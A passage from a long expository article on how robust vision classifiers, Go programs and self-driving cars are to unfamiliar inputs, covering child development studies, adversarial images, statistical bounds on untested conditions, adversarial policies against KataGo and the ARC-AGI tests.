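VGG-19 and ResNeXt processed about as many pictures as a young child on the higher count but were 15 to 30 per cent less robust. SWAG was about as accurate on distorted pictures as the adolescents, but its 7.2 billion training pictures are about nine times as many as all the fixations an adolescent has made. The exception is BiT-M. If repeats do not count, it learned from about as many pictures as a six- or seven-year-old has seen and was about as robust. (The paper says that this match assumes a new picture every second, but its own figures fit one every eight seconds.)

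These results are evidence against the idea that people are robust because they have seen billions of pictures, but they do not show that robustness is innate. By the age of five, a child has seen plenty of rain, dusk and dirty windows. Huber and colleagues tested no one under four, and they concede that four-year-olds are already quite old for developmental research. They suggest several reasons why children might need less data. Children see continuous scenes from their own viewpoint and can touch what they see. (Dreyfus went further, arguing that human intelligence depends on having needs and a body.) Evolution may also have given children useful assumptions about how objects behave. Dreaming and imagination may recombine what a child has seen into new training examples, in which case a count of fixations leaves out much of the child's data.

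The children's mistakes resembled those of adults. With noisy pictures, error consistency (agreement beyond chance on which pictures observers get right and wrong) averaged 0.36 between people of different age groups and 0.13 between people and networks. But only three adults took part in each experiment, and the youngest children in the noise experiment averaged 63 trials each. Some pairs of observers had as few as 20 pictures in common, far below the 1,000 trials that Klein and colleagues recommend, so only the large difference between the averages deserves much weight.

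### What practice adds, and in what order

Adults can become more robust with practice. *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks* (Jang and Tong, 2025) trained 20 people on 800 noisy pictures over four sessions. Each picture started as pure noise and gradually became clearer, until the participant stopped it and named the object. After training, they could recognise new pictures through more noise than before.

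A second experiment checked whether people had learned to see through noise in general. One group of 16 trained only on animals and another group of 16 only on inanimate objects, such as teapots and sports cars. All 16 people in the first group improved on new pictures of animals, and 13 of the 16 in the second improved on new pictures of inanimate objects. Neither group improved significantly on the kind it had not practised. They had apparently learned how particular things look in noise. (The difference between practised and unpractised categories was statistically weak in the second group.)

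Unlike people, ordinary networks that trained on noisy images of animals also got better at recognising noisy teapots. But when Jang and Tong first trained networks on moderate noise until they matched people's starting level, further training helped only with the kind of object practised, as it had with people. Jang and Tong infer that people have probably already learned a general tolerance for noise from rain, snow and dust. The similarity between these networks and people supports that view but doesn't prove it, because people who had inherited a tolerance for noise would start from the same level.

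The order of experience may matter too. Newborns have blurred vision, with poor colour and contrast, whereas networks usually train on sharp pictures from the start. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) combined decades of measurements of human vision, from birth to age 25, into a schedule for degrading training pictures. A ResNet-50 began with pictures as a newborn might see them, which became sharper, more colourful and richer in contrast as training went on.

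An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on 1.5 million images classified 34 per cent of cue-conflict pictures by shape. The version with the strongest developmental schedule did so for 90 per cent, which is within the human range. Part of the effect came from the order of the pictures, since shuffling the stages reduced the network's reliance on shape. Contrast mattered more than blur when the schedules were tested separately. A network whose sensitivity to contrast developed gradually classified 73 per cent by shape, compared with 41 per cent for one whose sharpness developed gradually.

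Networks trained on this schedule also coped better with corrupted pictures, but blur and low contrast were not new to them, because their training pictures had both. This objection applies less to a test of abstract shapes hidden in natural scenes, in which a network trained on the developmental schedule recognised 36 per cent of the shapes and an ordinary ResNet-50 only 9 per cent. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) also reports better robustness to corruptions after training networks on videos that imitate infants' colour vision, sharpness of sight and smoothly changing views.

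These experiments show that, for networks, a better schedule can partly replace more data. The evidence that children depend on such a schedule is less direct. Lu and colleagues mention that children born with cataracts can have lasting difficulty recognising how parts are arranged, even after surgery. They attribute this to missing part of normal visual development. That part would include the blurred early stage, but these children also missed everything else that vision provides in those months.

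### A glance and a longer look

Both explanations so far concern what someone brings to a picture. Robustness may also depend on what happens after the first glance, and adversarial images are one way to study this. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, asked 38 people to choose between two categories, such as cat and dog. They altered each photograph X so that ten convolutional networks would assign it to the wrong category of the pair. In symbols, they looked for the altered picture X′ that minimises

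−log P(y_target | X′), with ‖X′ − X‖∞ = ε.

Elsayed and colleagues required the largest change to any pixel to be exactly ε, which they set at 32 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The alteration was visible but small enough that someone with plenty of time would normally still name the original animal. They also blurred the outer parts of the networks' input to imitate human peripheral vision.

Each picture appeared for about 63 or 71 milliseconds before a series of masks. People made more mistakes on altered pictures than on clean ones. Any visible disturbance might have caused that, so a control condition used the same alteration turned upside down. People were less accurate with the alteration the right way up, clearly for pets and vegetables and marginally (p = 0.05) for spiders and snakes. In another condition, neither of the available answers was right. For example, a participant choosing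 between cat and dog might see an airplane altered to make networks answer "dog". People picked the targeted category more often than chance, so the alterations influenced what people saw as well as making the pictures harder to see.

Only 22 of the 35 people who classified pets showed the effect, doing worse with the alteration the right way up than with it upside down. For comparison, the alterations succeeded 57 to 89 per cent of the time against two networks that had not been used to design them.

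Elsayed and colleagues report that the altered pictures generally did not fool people who could look for as long as they liked. Their evidence for this is much weaker than their evidence about brief viewing. They invite readers to look at the pictures, and they measured the difference between brief and longer viewing for only one picture, a spider that people often mistook for a snake at a glance. The figure for longer viewing comes from an email survey of 13 participants.

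Even if the difference is real, it has two possible explanations. Signals that travel back from later to earlier stages of the brain may correct a mistaken first impression. Or people with unlimited time may be just as easy to fool with alterations designed for a brain that uses such signals, which researchers could not find by searching feedforward networks. The second possibility is hard to test because Elsayed and colleagues define the correct label as the one people give with unlimited time, so a picture that misled people even then would count as having changed category.

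Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images*, removed the time limit and instead asked people to guess which label a machine had given to an adversarial picture. In eight experiments on five sets of pictures, people chose the machine's label more often than chance, even for patterns that look meaningless. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data in *What Do Adversarial Images Tell Us About Human Vision?* and ran five new experiments. They found much weaker agreement, which depended on the pictures and the design of the experiment, and they found none for some well-known kinds of adversarial picture. People who guess the machine's label also may not be making its mistake, since someone may guess that a machine would call a pattern of yellow and black stripes a school bus without seeing a bus in it.

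Knowledge can improve recognition more than extra time does. *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood* (Milne, Lisi and colleagues, 2024) used two-tone images, which are photographs smoothed and reduced to pure black and white. Many look like meaningless patches until the viewer sees the original photograph, after which it is hard not to see the object. In a pilot test with nine adults, recognition rose from 61 to 94 per cent on one set of images and from 63 to 89 per cent on another after they saw the originals.

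In the main study, 72 children aged 4 to 12 and 13 adults saw each two-tone image, then the photograph it came from, and then the two-tone image again, and had to touch particular features such as a horse's ear. Adults found the features equally well whether or not they had recognised the image at first. The four- and five-year-olds benefited much less from the photograph, although they had seen it only moments before. When asked to touch a woman's mouth, many of them touched the mouth of a face that the patches on her forehead happened to form. By the age of 10 to 12, children did about as well as adults.

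Huber and colleagues found nearly adult robustness by about age five, while Milne and colleagues found it closer to ten. These results need not conflict, because the studies used different tasks. Recognising a chair in a noisy image shown for 300 milliseconds depends mostly on rapid processing, whereas making sense of a two-tone image requires using prior knowledge to reinterpret the whole picture. If the two skills develop separately, a network could match people on noisy images without being able to reinterpret two-tone ones.

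Milne and colleagues also tested three networks trained on ImageNet. The best, NASNet-Large, named about as many two-tone images as the four- and five-year-olds did without help, and AlexNet named none. None of the networks did better on two-tone versions of photographs from their own training data. This is a weak test of whether networks can use a cue, because training on a photograph among 1.3 million others is very different from having just seen it. A model that takes several pictures in one input could receive the photograph and the two-tone image together, as people in effect do.

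### How people fail

People also fail to recognize some heavily distorted images, so "human-level" is a lower standard than the phrase can suggest. In 58 of the 65 conditions that Xu and colleagues graded, people were significantly less accurate than on undistorted pictures. In 11, they did not significantly outperform guessing among the 16 categories. The adults in Milne's pilot failed to name almost four in ten of the two-tone images when they first saw them.

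People do much better under other kinds of shift. The trained labellers in Shankar and colleagues' study, for example, lost almost no accuracy on the re-collected ImageNet test. Human robustness therefore varies with the kind of shift, as a model's does, and people appear far more robust on a test of ordinary new photographs than on one of severe filtering.

Madan reports that several researchers, including his adviser Gabriel Kreiman, question whether people can generalise beyond their experience at all. He also writes that human generalisation has many limits, some of them surprising. People sometimes fail because they generalise too readily. Ilievski and colleagues give stereotyping as an example, and compare it with how language models replace specific facts with invented ones.

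### Whether the comparison is fair

A wrong answer can have causes unrelated to the ability under test. A child may know what a clock is and still point to the wrong icon. Competence is what a system knows or can do, and performance is what it shows under test conditions. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argues that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected this distinction. He recommends giving machines human limitations, giving people machine limitations, and adapting the task to each.

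The blurring in Elsayed and colleagues' experiment is an example of the first recommendation, and the brief exposures are an example of the second. Developmental psychologists make similar checks when they compare children with adults. Milne and colleagues left out any photograph that a child could not name. They also had children touch the same features on the clear photograph, so poor aim or misunderstood instructions were unlikely to explain failures on the two-tone images.

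In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2023), the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that common criticisms of neural networks are biased in favour of people. He says that critics who call networks brittle and hungry for data are comparing them with an idealised picture of human thought. If each view of an object and each replay in memory counts as a separate example, people also learn from enormous amounts of data. Huber and colleagues' estimates address part of this argument by counting every fixation as a picture. Even then, the most robust network they tested needed far more pictures than an adolescent. Counting replays as well could narrow the gap, but nobody knows by how much.

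Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) see a bias in the opposite direction. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, they argue that researchers credit networks with human-like vision because the networks predict human answers or brain activity on large collections of images. A network can make such predictions using features quite different from those people use. They recommend experiments that change one feature at a time to test a specific hypothesis, and say that networks explain almost none of the findings psychologists have obtained this way.

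Cue-conflict pictures are a simple experiment of this kind, and limited performance does not easily explain the results, because no single answer is right and people and networks both give clear answers that follow different cues. Yet Lu and colleagues made a network follow shape about as often as people do by changing its training but not its architecture. The preference for texture is therefore a real difference in how the usual networks recognise objects, but not a limit on what such networks can learn.

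### Whether machines should resemble people

Where models are already more accurate than people, making them more human-like could make them less accurate. Lu and colleagues found such a trade-off between following shape and recognising ordinary pictures. A network that followed shape in 83 per cent of cases was about 4 points less accurate than the ordinary one. A milder version of the training schedule raised shape-following from 34 to 70 per cent and improved accuracy by 2 points, so only the further increase reduced accuracy.

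One reason to make models rely on the same features as people is that people may cope with shifts that no test includes, and such models might inherit that ability. The developmental schedule gives this idea some support, because networks trained on it improved on several different tests at once. Geirhos and colleagues found that adversarial training also made networks rely more on shape, but left them slightly less accurate on distorted pictures overall. Relying on shape is therefore not enough to make a network robust, and the benefit may depend on how the network comes to rely on it.

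Ilievski and colleagues argue that people and machines can work together without being alike. A system can act according to people's preferences without having similar abilities. For teamwork, its conclusions have to fit human concepts, but it can reach them differently. They describe people and machines as having complementary strengths, since people learn from few examples and recombine what they know, while statistical systems handle large and complex data efficiently.

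Complementary strengths help only if someone can tell which partner is right when they disagree. Suppose a doctor and a program each read 100 scans and get 90 right. If they are wrong about the same ten, neither can correct the other. If their errors fall on different scans, a perfect judge could get all 100 right by choosing between them, but tossing a coin whenever they disagree would still get only 90 right on average. According to Ilievski and colleagues, teams of people and AI systems do worse in many fields than the best person or the best system working alone.

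A machine's errors can be easier to catch when they differ from the errors a person would make. Ilievski and colleagues note that an expert can easily spot a language model's invented facts but is likely to miss a mistake that the expert would also have made. This is an argument against human-like errors wherever a person checks the machine's work. The argument is weaker for pictures so distorted that the person can hardly recognise anything in them, because someone who cannot see the object has little basis for rejecting any answer, even one very unlike a person's.

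## What a finite test can say about untested situations

All the scores so far come from a limited number of inputs, but people want to make claims about inputs that nobody has tried. Statistics alone supports only one such inference, from a random sample to the distribution it came from.

### What sampling supports

Suppose a system fails on a share p of the inputs in some distribution, and someone tests it on n inputs drawn independently from that distribution. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. It drops below 5 per cent once p exceeds

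1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A clean run of n trials therefore puts the failure rate below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. If the true rate were higher, so clean a run would happen less than one time in twenty. A thousand correct answers in a row put the rate below 0.3 per cent, and it takes three million to put it below one in a million.

What counts as a trial depends on the claim. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruption test, each foggy photograph is a trial for a claim about foggy photographs, but a claim about corruptions in general has only 15 trials, one for each kind of corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose those 15 by judgement, so the results give no statistical bound on how many other kinds would make a model fail. Even if they had drawn the 15 at random from all the corruptions a camera might encounter, and a model had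 handled every one, a 95 per cent confidence interval would still allow it to fail on as many as 18 per cent of all kinds.

### When some conditions are untested

Often a test covers most of the conditions of use but not all. Say the covered conditions make up 95 per cent of use, the system's error rate in them is 2 per cent, and nobody has tested the rest. If the error rate in the untested conditions is e, the overall rate is

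0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × e.

Since e can be anything from 0 to 1, the overall error rate lies between 1.9 and 6.9 per cent. More testing in the covered conditions would estimate the 2 per cent more precisely but leave the range 5 points wide. Extending the test to half of the untested conditions would halve the width. If the error rate in the newly tested conditions were also 2 per cent, the range would be 1.95 to 4.45 per cent.

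The general version uses the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event:

TV(P,Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A.

"The system gives a wrong answer" is one such event. Its probability is R(P) in the test and R(Q) in use, so

|R(Q) − R(P)| ≤ TV(P,Q).

If the untested conditions never occur in the test, the distance in the example is 0.05, and the bound allows overall error rates from 0 to 7 per cent. This range is slightly wider than the exact one because the bound does not account for the tested conditions keeping their relative proportions.

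The bound holds for any system and any kind of shift, but it is useless for most robustness tests. If every picture in use has snow on it and no picture in the test does, the two distributions do not overlap. The distance between them is then 1, so the bound does not rule out any error rate.

Stronger assumptions give tighter bounds. Suppose that only the proportions of the tested groups, such as patients of different ages, change in use, while the distribution of inputs within each group stays the same. The overall error rate is then a weighted average of the groups' error rates, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. A model with error rates of 1, 3 and 12 per cent on three groups has an overall error rate of at most 12 per cent in any mixture.

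A looser assumption is that the right label for each input stays the same and no input becomes more than B times as likely as before. Then R(Q) ≤ B · R(P), where R(P) is the error rate in the test and R(Q) is the error rate in use. If beach pictures rise from 1 to 20 per cent of the total and no picture becomes more than 20 times as likely, B is 20, and a model with an error rate of 0.3 per cent in the test cannot exceed 6 per cent in use.

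Neither assumption helps with inputs that had no chance of appearing in the test. For those, one might assume that errors become more likely only gradually as inputs change. If the probability of an error changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, then

|R(Q) − R(P)| ≤ L · W(P,Q),

where W, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance by which inputs must move to turn one distribution into the other. On this assumption, results for light and heavy fog do say something about moderate fog.

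A suitable measure of distance is hard to find. Spratling (2023), in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, points out that distance between pixels often has little to do with how hard an image is to classify. Two photographs of one object from different angles can differ in nearly every pixel and both be easy to classify, while an adversarial change that people hardly notice can make a classifier fail. Because such a small change can cause an error, L is enormous and the bound is again useless.

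Spratling also argues that the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data is arbitrary, because every picture outside the training set is new to the classifier. That is a fair point about single pictures, but the 3/n rule depends on how the testers drew their sample, which they usually know, not on how familiar any one picture looks.

### Driving

Kalra and Paddock applied the sampling argument to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American road deaths ran at about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a self-driving fleet has no higher a death rate, the fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million), or about 275 million miles, without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20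 per cent requires observing about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human rate.

Less severe crashes are more frequent, so estimating their rate takes fewer miles. By September 2025, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had reported about 127 million miles without a human driver. It reported roughly 90 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than it estimated human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Although the figures are the company's own, they are strong evidence about serious injuries on those roads. They are much weaker evidence about deaths, and they do not cover cities or weather in which the cars have not driven.

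It also does not cover every event in the cities where they have. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets and added to the congestion. The company had planned for dark traffic lights, and said its cars treat a junction without working lights as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. According to Waymo, so many requests came in at once that some cars had to wait for a reply. By its count, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day.

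A test of single cars at dark junctions could have missed this failure even though it included the right condition. The 3/n rule assumes independent trials, but cars that rely on the same software and support staff can get stuck at the same time. The stoppages would also barely show up in a safety record that counts injuries.

### Searching for failures

A fixed test suite estimates how often a system fails in the conditions the suite's designers chose. Researchers can also search for failures, using the system's answer to each input to choose the next input. This can lead them to conditions nobody had thought to list. One confirmed failure proves the system can fail, no matter how many ordinary tests it has passed.

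A search does not give a failure rate, because it doesn't sample at random. If it finds nothing, the system may be sound, or the search may have been too short or badly designed. The amount of computation a search uses is therefore part of its result. A failure that takes an hour to find on a laptop suggests a weaker system than one that takes a year on a large cluster.

A broader test suite is a partial alternative. Spratling recommends testing every classifier on five kinds of images: clean, corrupted and adversarial images of known objects, images of objects from classes absent from training, and images that show nothing recognisable. He found that classifiers trained with methods thought to give the best robustness still made mistakes on some of these. Improving one result can worsen another. For example, a classifier that tolerates large changes in appearance may also be more likely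 to label an unfamiliar animal as one it knows. Testing all five kinds would reveal that trade-off, but the suite would still cover only the kinds of images its designers chose to include.

### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

The clearest example of a failure that ordinary play did not reveal comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and a player captures an opponent's group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a Go program published in 2019, learned mainly by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the number of visits per move measures how much it searches.

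In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs, called adversaries, solely to beat KataGo. Each adversary played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the network's internal settings. The researchers started each adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones as it improved.

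Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then added a rule to KataGo that prevented such passes, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

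By the 3/n rule, that result puts the patched program's failure rate against this adversary below 0.3 per cent. Repeating the training against the patched program produced a second adversary, which won all 1,048 games against the program playing without search. The 0.3 per cent bound was correct for the first adversary but could not be used to predict the failure rate against the second.

The second adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and often falls only one move before the capture. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the adversary still won most games. It won 97.3 per cent of games at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo is already well above the best human players. At ten million visits, which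 would take more than an hour per move on good home hardware, the adversary won 72 per cent of 50 games.

This adversary wins by exploiting one flaw, and it is otherwise weak enough that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned to exploit the same flaw by studying the adversary's games. Without help from a computer, he then won more than 90 per cent of his own games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

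People had used KataGo for years as a training partner and to analyse games, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw before. It had won an enormous number of games, but hardly any of them can have involved an opponent who tried to exploit the flaw.

### Attempts to defend the programs

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of the program's practice games from positions in which the trick was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network at 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved networks, it won 47 per cent of games against that new network at 4,096 visits, using a variant of the trick.

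Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested defences more thoroughly. They considered Go a favourable case because the programs' average play is far above human level, an attacker can only make legal moves, and beginners can learn to avoid the trick. Besides KataGo's own defence, they tried nine rounds of training an adversary and then retraining KataGo against it. They also built a program around a vision transformer, because KataGo's developer had suggested that the flaw might come from the convolutional design that most Go programs use.

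| Program under attack | Defence | Visits per move | Games won by a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Practice on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Repeated retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
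| Transformer program | Different network design | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows are not a ranking of the defences, because the adversaries had different amounts of training and the programs searched to different depths. *Beyond the Board*, the research institute FAR.AI's account of these experiments, gives a lower figure of 27 per cent for the December 2023 network when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

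All three defences increased the computing power needed for an attack, and each of the two training-based defences worked well against the attacks it was trained on. The final program from the nine rounds beat all the earlier adversaries. But Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary with less than 5 per cent of the computing power used for that program, and it won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits. It won only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits, so attacks trained with this little computing power no longer worked against deep search.

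Most of the successful attacks were again rings, with slight variations in their size or the stones inside them. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against, but a network trained on some of them often failed on the next. One adversary used a different attack, in which it got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason and a rule against repeating positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing. This adversary won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits but did worse against deeper search.

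The transformer also lost to the attacks, so Tseng and colleagues ruled out the convolutional design as the cause. They think the most likely cause is training by self-play, in which a program plays only opponents that choose moves exactly as it does, but they have not tested this directly. They also suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might remove the weakness, but finding attacks took them 18 times as much computing power as training the defence.

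The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024. KataGo has since released transformer networks, and *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports that they misread complicated fights less often. This is evidence that the new networks are stronger, but a lack of strength was not the problem. What happened to the earlier transformer program gives little reason to expect the new design to remove the flaw by itself.

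In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone handicap in his favour. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes calm, territorial play in the deciding game and mentions nothing like the ring trick. Shin said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently even with the two stones. So Shin needed a two-stone head start to win by ordinary means, whereas a researcher who knew the flaw had beaten an earlier KataGo after giving it a nine-stone head start.

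### Pictures that make two models disagree

Researchers can search for unusual pictures in a similar way by making controversial stimuli, on which two models give confident, conflicting answers. People then say what they see, and at least one model must disagree with them. Earlier work made small, simple pictures on which adversarially trained models disagreed, but people often could not recognise what the pictures showed.

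Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, kept the pictures recognisable by searching only among those that an image generator can produce. They used four ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers, all adversarially trained with changes of up to 4 steps per pixel on a scale of 0 to 255. For each pair of classifiers f and g, they chose two categories A and B, such as lion and race car, and adjusted the generator's input u to minimise

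−log f(A | x(u)) − log g(B | x(u)),

where x(u) is the picture it produces. The sum is small only if f is confident that the picture shows A and g is confident that it shows B. The search used only the classifiers' output probabilities. It tried 22 candidates at a time, kept moving towards the better ones and stopped after at most 500 rounds.

The three best pictures for each combination of six classifier pairs and 56 ordered category pairs gave 1,008 pictures in total. Sixty people each judged 168 of them online, so ten people saw each picture. They chose between the two categories and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing, with no time limit.

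| Predictor of a person's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers, on pictures made to mislead one of its pair | 48.6–51.3% |
| Majority of the other nine people, on the same pictures | 85.0–86.8% |
| The four classifiers, on pictures made with the other three | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further robust classifiers, average over all pictures | 67.3% |
| One other person, average over all pictures | 81.3% |

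The first row is less damaging than it looks, because the average agreement for each pair of classifiers has to be 50 per cent, the same as guessing would give. The two classifiers in a pair give opposite answers to every picture made with them, so each human answer agrees with exactly one of the two. Even two classifiers that agreed with people on 99 per cent of ordinary pictures would average 50 per cent here, because the search keeps only pictures on which they disagree. The average over all four classifiers is fixed in the same way, and the four published figures do average 50.0.

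The design allows one classifier to score well while the others score lower. Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one classifier's preferences, with as much variation as real people show, and that classifier reached between 85.5 and 87.9 per cent agreement. No classifier came near this level of agreement with real people. The first row therefore shows that none of the four matches people much better than the others, but it does not show that their judgements are unrelated to human ones.

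The same caution applies to pictures on which people were unanimous or certain. On pictures that all ten people put in the same category, the four classifiers still scored between 45.3 and 54.5 per cent, but their average on those pictures is also fixed at 50 per cent. A measure that takes confidence into account isn't fixed in this way. On that measure, the two convolutional networks had a weak positive match with people, and the transformers had no clear match.

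The 17 further classifiers are the stronger evidence. They came from RobustBench, a public ranking of models by resistance to adversarial alterations. Reznik and colleagues used none of them to make or select the pictures, and excluded models derived from two of the original four, so the design does not force these 17 towards 50 per cent. Their individual scores ran from 60.7 to 73.2 per cent, all below the 81.3 per cent average agreement between two people. The average gap is 14 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 11.9 to 16.0. The classifiers' average agreement with people exceeds the 50 per cent expected from guessing by a little over half as much as people's agreement with one another does.

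Even this comparison probably favours people. The set contains only pictures on which two robust classifiers disagreed, and the other 17 probably share some of their mistakes because they had similar training and often similar designs. Nobody chose pictures on which particular people disagree. The 67.3 per cent therefore likely understates how well such classifiers match people on ordinary pictures. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that individual people may also have blind spots, which a search aimed at one person might expose if such a search were possible.

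Classifiers that better resisted adversarial alterations did not agree with people more, although 17 models are too few to rule out a modest relationship. Reznik and colleagues' explanation is that adversarial training fixes a classifier's answers only in a small region around each natural photograph, and most of the new pictures lie outside those regions. Adversarially trained networks also do poorly on rotated photographs, which fits this explanation.

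### How much a rare failure matters

A developer may reply that failures found by searching rarely occur in use. Cameras don't take pictures that an image generator has tuned to make two classifiers disagree, and KataGo's users went years without encountering the ring trick. A random sample of next month's inputs would be better evidence of how often a system will fail that month than any search would.

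The objection is strong for controversial stimuli. They show that the classifiers draw the boundaries between categories differently from people, which would matter in practice if such differences also predicted errors on real but unfamiliar pictures, but Reznik and colleagues did not test that. Searches confined to real data are less open to the objection. For example, OODSelect chose its wildlife pictures from real camera-trap photos, so they are at least as common as their share of the test set.

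For Go, the reply holds only if opponents do not know about the flaw. After Wang and colleagues published it, other people used it to beat several leading programs, including some the researchers had never attacked. A failure that an opponent can produce on purpose becomes common once someone has a reason to produce it. Past failure rates are therefore a poor guide to future ones wherever people gain from a system's mistakes, as they do with spam filters and fraud detection.

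Rare failures can matter at scale even when nobody is trying to cause them. If a system fails on one input in ten million, a random test of a million inputs has about a 10 per cent chance of including a failure. A service that handles a billion inputs a day would fail about a hundred times a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the failures are, for example whether they are mislabelled holiday photographs or missed tumours.

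When a search finds a failure, researchers can estimate how common it is if they can describe what the failing inputs share. They can then look for that feature in a random sample of inputs from actual use. If none of 3,000 sampled inputs has it, it occurs in fewer than about one in 1,000, as long as the inputs keep coming from the same source. The ring trick can be described simply enough that amateurs can recognise it on a board. The pictures OODSelect found still lack such a description, so nobody can yet count similar ones elsewhere.

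## Tests made of unfamiliar tasks: the ARC-AGI series

The tests described so far keep the task the same and change the inputs. A classifier still has to name the object in a distorted photograph, and KataGo still has to win at Go against an opponent that plays strangely. A more demanding kind of test changes the task itself, so the system first has to work out what to do. The best-known tests of this kind are the three versions of ARC-AGI, short for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence.

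### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

François Chollet was a researcher at Google when he proposed the first version in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Since a machine's skill may come from its programmers or from enormous amounts of practice, he proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. For a system that reaches a given level of skill at a task, the core of his measure is the ratio

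generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system met during practice. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system had from the start, and experience is the relevant information it gained from practice. Suppose two systems master a task of difficulty 0.6, both with priors of 0.1. If the first needed experience of 0.2 and the second 1.1, the first scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2 and the second scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 1.1) = 0.5. The full measure averages such ratios over a range of tasks.

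Chollet defined these quantities through the lengths of the shortest programs that solve a task, which nobody can compute in general. ARC-AGI is a practical substitute. It gives only a few examples of each task and relies on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and can be counted. The test tasks must also meet Chollet's developer-aware standard, which means they are new to both the system and its developer.

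*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is a dialogue about the proposal. One speaker doubts that efficiency in acquiring skills is all there is to intelligence, but accepts that it is a manifestation of intelligence. That is enough to make the test informative without equating a high score with intelligence.

### One puzzle and two rules

An invented puzzle shows how the first two versions work. Each input is a row of coloured cells. In the first example, the row is green, green, blue, green, green, and the answer is one blue cell. In the second, the row is red, yellow, cyan, and the answer is one yellow cell. The solver then has to give the answer for a new row of magenta, red, maroon.

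Both answers are a single cell whose colour appears in the row. "The colour in the middle" fits both examples and gives red for the new row. "The rarest colour" fits the first example, where the answer is blue, but it does not explain why the second answer is yellow, because the three colours in that row appear equally often.

Language models usually receive the colours as digits. With the standard codes, the two example rows are 3 3 1 3 3 and 2 4 8, and the new row is 6 2 9. A different rule then also fits the examples: find the rarest digits and return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. This gives 1 and 4, as required, but for the new row it gives 6, which is magenta. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 stated almost exactly this rule for a similar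 puzzle, where the rule happened to produce the right answer.

### The static puzzles

ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, and ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. An answer counts only if every cell is right. Chollet published 800 of the original 1,000 tasks and held back the rest. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he founded with Mike Knoop, now runs the tests. It keeps a private set for competition entries and a "semi-private" set for commercial models, because testing those models means sending the tasks to their developers' servers.

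| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Competition winner | about 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Best competition entry | 53.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Late 2024 | o3 preview, high effort | 88% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
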